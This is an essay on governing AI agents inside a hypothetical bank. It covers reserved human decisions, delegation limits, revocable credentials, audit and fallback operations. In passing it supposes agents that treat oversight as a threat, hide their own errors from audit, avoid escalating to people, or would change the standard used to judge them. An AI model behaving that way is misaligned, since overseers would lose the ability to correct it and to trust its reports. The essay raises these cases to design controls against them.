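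The other serious objection is that the parent organisation may be badly governed. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) examines systems in which every action must pass through an enforced policy. It warns that such a system will carry out a bad policy faithfully, and that only human judgement can establish whether a policy is right. If the bank's board decided to make refunds as hard as possible to get, obedient agents would do more harm than agents that sometimes ignored the board's decision.

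### Do AI companies have these functions?

*Pathways to AGI* raises this objection against the companies that build the most capable models. It considers it entirely plausible that they are "structurally non-viable" in Beer's sense, for four reasons. It argues that they generally move too slowly to govern what they sell and are too secretive to explain it. It also argues that commercial pressure keeps them from stopping work on new models, and that poor coordination keeps their safety work, product releases and long-term plans from fitting together.

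The commercial argument bears directly on the policy function. A company that can't pause for commercial reasons has already settled many conflicts between present operations and future needs in favour of the present. In their report, Fletcher and Khan cite as evidence the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 and the departures that followed. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team there working on the control of very capable AI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that OpenAI's safety culture and processes had not kept pace with its product and capabilities teams. Fletcher and Khan also find that safety researchers tended to leave for Anthropic or new ventures, so the largest laboratory lost people who might have argued for caution.

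This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the general claim. Departures and public statements show conflict over policy, which is different from having no policy function. Fletcher and Khan do not examine each company function by function, and they describe exceptions themselves, crediting Anthropic with some of the strongest evidence that developers can build safety into a system and Microsoft with setting up governance before it deployed its products. The companies have also grown rapidly, which is some evidence against calling them non-viable. Much of the argument is easier to defend as a claim about governability, since a company can prosper for years while outsiders have little power to correct it.

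The argument matters for the bank because the bank is one level in a recursive structure. Fletcher and Khan describe models inside agents, agents inside platforms, platforms inside institutions, and institutions inside systems of regulation. The bank's policy sets its agents' permissions but does not control the training of the model they run on. If the model's developer changes or withdraws it under commercial pressure, the bank's board has no say in the decision, but the bank can test each new version before using it and keep a second supplier ready.

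Adding another level above the parent helps only if that level works. Telukunta and colleagues note that who governs the governor is a long-standing question in cybernetics. For a bank, regulators and courts are part of the answer, but they can act only on what they can find out.

### Nine decisions to keep for people

None of these arrangements specifies exactly which decisions people should keep. Johnson and Naimi, at Purdue University, propose nine kinds of decision. They designed their framework for organisations whose agents generate their own goals, so it needs firm limits on what those goals can lead to. The examples here are for the imaginary bank.

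| Kind of decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal | Adopting a new ground for refusing disputes |
| Equity | Giving a partner firm a share in the business |
| Public commitment | Announcing that every customer will get an answer within a day |
| Customer commitment | Promising one customer a refund outside the normal terms |
| Security exception | Skipping an identity check during a system failure |
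| Production risk | Letting a new model work on live accounts |
| Privacy | Sending customer records to a new outside service |
| Employment | Dismissing a human reviewer |
| Ethical | Deciding whether to pursue a debt owed by someone in distress |

"Equity" seems more likely to mean ownership than fairness, since the framework covers spin-off businesses, but the bank should reserve major decisions about fairness too.

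Johnson and Naimi propose, from their review of sources, that severe failures concentrate at these nine points. They required at least three independent sources for each such proposition, but did not measure whether reserving the decisions prevents harm. They also analysed about 48 reported incidents, but used different categories and attributed much of the severity to failures of governance and failures to keep different customers' systems apart. That analysis therefore supports the nine points only indirectly.

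Taken literally, the list would also overwhelm the bank's reviewers, who can examine only 300 of its 20,000 daily cases. Nearly every case involves a commitment to a customer and private information. People can instead approve the terms on which agents give refunds. Agents would then routinely promise refunds within those terms, and people would decide only the exceptions, including any new terms.

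The list doesn't name changes to the oversight system as a separate kind of decision. Johnson and Naimi's framework partly covers them elsewhere, by automatically sending agents' proposed goals about security and governance to a person for approval. The bank should add a tenth kind, covering any change to permissions, audit, alarms or the means of stopping the agents.

Agents also have to stop when they reach a reserved decision, but ordinary instructions can push them to continue. Johnson and Naimi found that their own instructions pressed agents to reach a final result in every case. They rewrote that passage so that refusing, gathering more information and escalating to a person all counted as complete outcomes. On the task that other changes had helped least, the score rose from 0 to 1. The result comes from very few tasks, but it suggests an easy precaution. The bank should count a justified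 referral as a finished case, because otherwise its agents will have a reason to avoid referrals.

Johnson and Naimi would keep people at these nine points however capable the models become, because the failures that instructions can't fix are among the most damaging. That argument will weaken if agents make fewer mistakes than people. A stronger reason is that these decisions make commitments on behalf of people who must answer for them, and greater accuracy doesn't give an agent the right to change what the bank owes its customers.

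### Who does what at the bank

The bank can combine these arrangements. It can treat the AI organisation as an operating unit, divide decisions inside the unit into rings, and reserve the nine kinds of decision and any changes to oversight for people. It can still use feedback to improve how agents treat customers, as long as the agents can't rewrite the charter.

| Function | Who performs it | Reason | Who can revoke the authority |
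|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Agents, except for reserved decisions | People can't settle 20,000 cases a day, and many mistakes are reversible | The team's human overseer, by withdrawing permissions or pausing the team |
| Coordination | Agents and ordinary software | Timing and record-keeping need speed more than judgement | Operations staff, by restoring an earlier set of rules |
| Control | Both: agents move capacity within limits that people set | Demand changes by the hour, but budgets decide which customers wait | The operations manager, by freezing the orchestrator and returning to fixed allocations |
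| Audit | Both: programs and separate agents check, and an employee signs | Checking needs scale, and a conclusion needs someone to answer for it | The head of internal audit, but never the managers under audit |
| Anticipation | Both: agents scan and forecast, and people choose subjects and plan oversight | Agents can watch more sources, but may count oversight as a threat | The executives, while control has no power to silence a forecast |
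| Policy | People, with proposals and objections from agents | Those under correction should not decide whether correction is legitimate | The board can overrule executives, and shareholders can replace the board |
| Alarm channel | Both: anyone can raise an alarm, programs measure, and a person responds | Danger may appear anywhere, but someone must have authority to act | The responsible executive, with internal audit's agreement |

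Agents and people should therefore share anticipation, but people alone should hold policy. A poor forecast can do only limited harm if people compare it with other forecasts and later with events. An agent with authority over policy, however, could change the standard people use to judge it.

These powers work only if software enforces them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for this, including that no agent has more authority than whoever delegated to it. If authority passes from a manager to the orchestrator and then to a case agent, the agent's limit is

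agent's limit ≤ orchestrator's limit ≤ manager's limit

Suppose all three can approve refunds of up to $1,000. If the bank cuts the manager's limit to $200, every agent further down the chain should immediately lose the power to approve more than $200. The software must therefore check the whole chain each time an agent acts, because a permission copied into the agent's records last week would still show $1,000.

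The bank also has to know whose authority it is withdrawing. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that the company can revoke. It cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68 per cent of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. If agents and employees shared an account, revoking the account's access would lock out the employees trying to fix the problem.

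Some authority can shrink automatically as agents make errors. Telukunta and colleagues propose linking agents' autonomy to an allowance for bad decisions. For example, if the bank allows a team 20 serious errors a month, the team's refund limit could halve after 10 and fall to zero after 20. Audit has to count the errors, because the team has a reason not to report its own.

Finally, the bank needs a way to operate without the agents. Its five reviewers could settle only 300 cases a day by hand, so executives might hesitate to stop the agents even in an emergency. The bank could stop all the agents if it had an older, simpler program that can block lost cards and enough trained staff to help customers in urgent need.
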